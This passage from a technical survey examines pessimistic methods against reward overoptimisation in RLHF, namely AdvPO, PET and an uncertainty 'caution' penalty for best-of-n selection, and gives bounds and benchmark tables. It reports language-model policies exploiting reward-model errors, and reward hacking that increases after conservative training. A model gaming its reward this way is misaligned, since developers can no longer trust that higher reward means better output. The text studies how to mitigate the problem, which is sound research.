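Zhang, Ton and colleagues then search for the plausible reward function that is worst for the policy's responses as a whole. Suppose one plausible function gives two responses rewards of 1 and 3, and another gives them 3 and 1. Taking the worst case for each response separately gives both a reward of 1, but a policy that produces them equally often averages 2 under either function. Using a single worst-case function is therefore less pessimistic, much as CPPO's single budget for the whole dataset is less restrictive than separate penalties. They report that their method, AdvPO, improved on standard PPO and on methods that penalise each response separately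 in human-assisted evaluations of dialogue and summarisation. These evaluations are closer to a test against human judgement than the other experiments here.

PET, short for pessimistic reward fine-tuning, changes the reward model itself. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, first train an ordinary reward model. They then repeatedly select the best of n responses under the current reward model and update it to minimise

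(average reward of the selected responses − average reward of reference responses) + β × preference loss

The first part lowers the rewards of responses that the model currently overrates relative to the reference, and the second keeps the model's predictions consistent with the human comparisons. This applies RAMBO's approach to the reward model instead of the dynamics model.

Their theorem compares PET's best-of-n policy with any other best-of-n policy that the data cover. For N comparisons and rewards between −R and R, the difference in true reward is at most

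(1 + exp(R))² (C² + 1) √(6L) / (4√N)

with high probability. C is a coverage coefficient, and L is a logarithm that grows with the complexity of the reward-model class. With R = 1, C = 2, L = 10 and 100,000 comparisons, the bound is 0.42 on a range of 2. With R = 5, it is 684 on a range of 10 and guarantees nothing. The theorem also assumes that the true human reward belongs to the model class, and it does not cover a policy trained with PPO.

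Xu, Kang and colleagues tested PET on summarisation with policies and reward models of one billion parameters. The language model Qwen2.5-32B compared each generated summary with a human one. The table gives win rates after PPO training, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets:

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
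| PET | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, training against the ordinary reward model failed badly, but PET prevented this. PET's policy performed well despite being far from the reference policy, so a large KL divergence does not by itself indicate overoptimisation. However, PET beat ordinary PPO with a KL penalty by only 0.6 points. In a direct comparison of summaries, PET's policy won against the six alternatives between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time.

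PET also raised the win rate of best-of-64 selection from 32.0% to 39.2%. At n = 128 the gap was smaller, with PET at 36.8% and the ordinary reward model at 34.2%. The ordinary reward model's win rate did not fall at any step as n rose from 16 to 128, so this test shows that PET chose better summaries but not that it prevented overoptimisation.

On a task of writing positive continuations of film reviews, PET scored 98.3 and PPO with a KL penalty scored 91.8. This test was also synthetic, because the same language model produced the preference labels and rated the sentiment.

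### Selecting answers that can be checked

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) test pessimistic best-of-n selection on mathematics and reasoning problems with known answers, where quality can be measured without another reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical responses. A new response with a large prediction error is probably unusual, so the method subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward. They call this penalty "caution" because exploration methods use similar prediction errors as a curiosity bonus.

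They trained the predictor on responses to the training problems of GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated the responses, both here and in the tests. They then tested selection on GSM8K, the harder MATH-500 and the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, with up to 512 responses per problem. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first at the best number of responses and then at 512:

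| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Lowest penalty only | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

Selecting responses by reward became harmful as the number of responses grew, especially on BIG-Bench Hard. Subtracting the penalty prevented most of the loss on GSM8K and part of it on the two harder sets, where ignoring the reward and choosing the most familiar response worked best. On those sets, the penalty helps by keeping the selection close to typical responses, as in the survival instinct of offline reinforcement learning, rather than by making a useful reward more reliable.

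Part of the effect may come from formatting. In an example from the paper, the reward model gave a higher score to a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format, while the penalty was smaller for a short, correct answer in the right format. Penalising unfamiliar answers helps when typical answers are correct and well formatted, but it could lower the score of a correct answer that uses an unusual method.

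In a separate test of the penalty's weight on GSM8K, accuracy at 512 responses rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 81.0% at a relative weight of 0.8, and was 79.8% when only the penalty counted. Accuracy reached at most 74.9% when the predictor was trained to match the output of a random network instead of the reward model's representation. The most accurate predictors did not produce the best penalties. Yu, Wu and Block suggest that such predictors also reconstruct the representations of unusual responses well, so their errors no longer distinguish unusual responses from typical ones.

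### What carries over from dynamics models

The mathematics of pessimism transfers well to reward models. The max-min problem, the soft worst case and the dependence on coverage reappear. Because there is only a single decision, the bounds avoid the factors of 1/(1 − γ) that make MOPO's and MOReL's guarantees loose, but they still contain constants that grow exponentially with the range of rewards.

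The experiments support using several diverse reward models more strongly than they support any particular penalty on their disagreement. An ensemble does little about errors that come from shared pretraining or labels, and Eisenstein and colleagues show that a policy optimised against the ensemble learns to exploit them. This limitation is more serious for reward models than for dynamics models. More recordings of a robot can correct a dynamics model's wrong predictions about the situations they cover, but more labels from people with the same bias make every reward model more confident in that bias.

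The offline restriction is also less strict for language models, because developers can usually generate new responses and ask people to judge them. Ross and Bagnell recommended this kind of correction for dynamics models. Coste and colleagues kept their reward models fixed during training and leave open whether ensembles would help as much if developers regularly retrained them on new judgements. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative offline training can increase reward hacking when a reasoning model later continues learning online. That training keeps the policy close to a reference policy rather than penalising reward uncertainty, so the result is not direct evidence against uncertainty penalties.

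There is limited evidence that companies use uncertainty penalties commercially. Eisenstein and colleagues worked at Google DeepMind and Google Research, and two of the lead researchers on AdvPO worked at ByteDance, but their papers describe research experiments and do not establish that either company uses these penalties to train its released models. There is clearer evidence of commercial use for the penalty for leaving the reference policy, which Zhu and colleagues describe as part of the training of OpenAI's InstructGPT.
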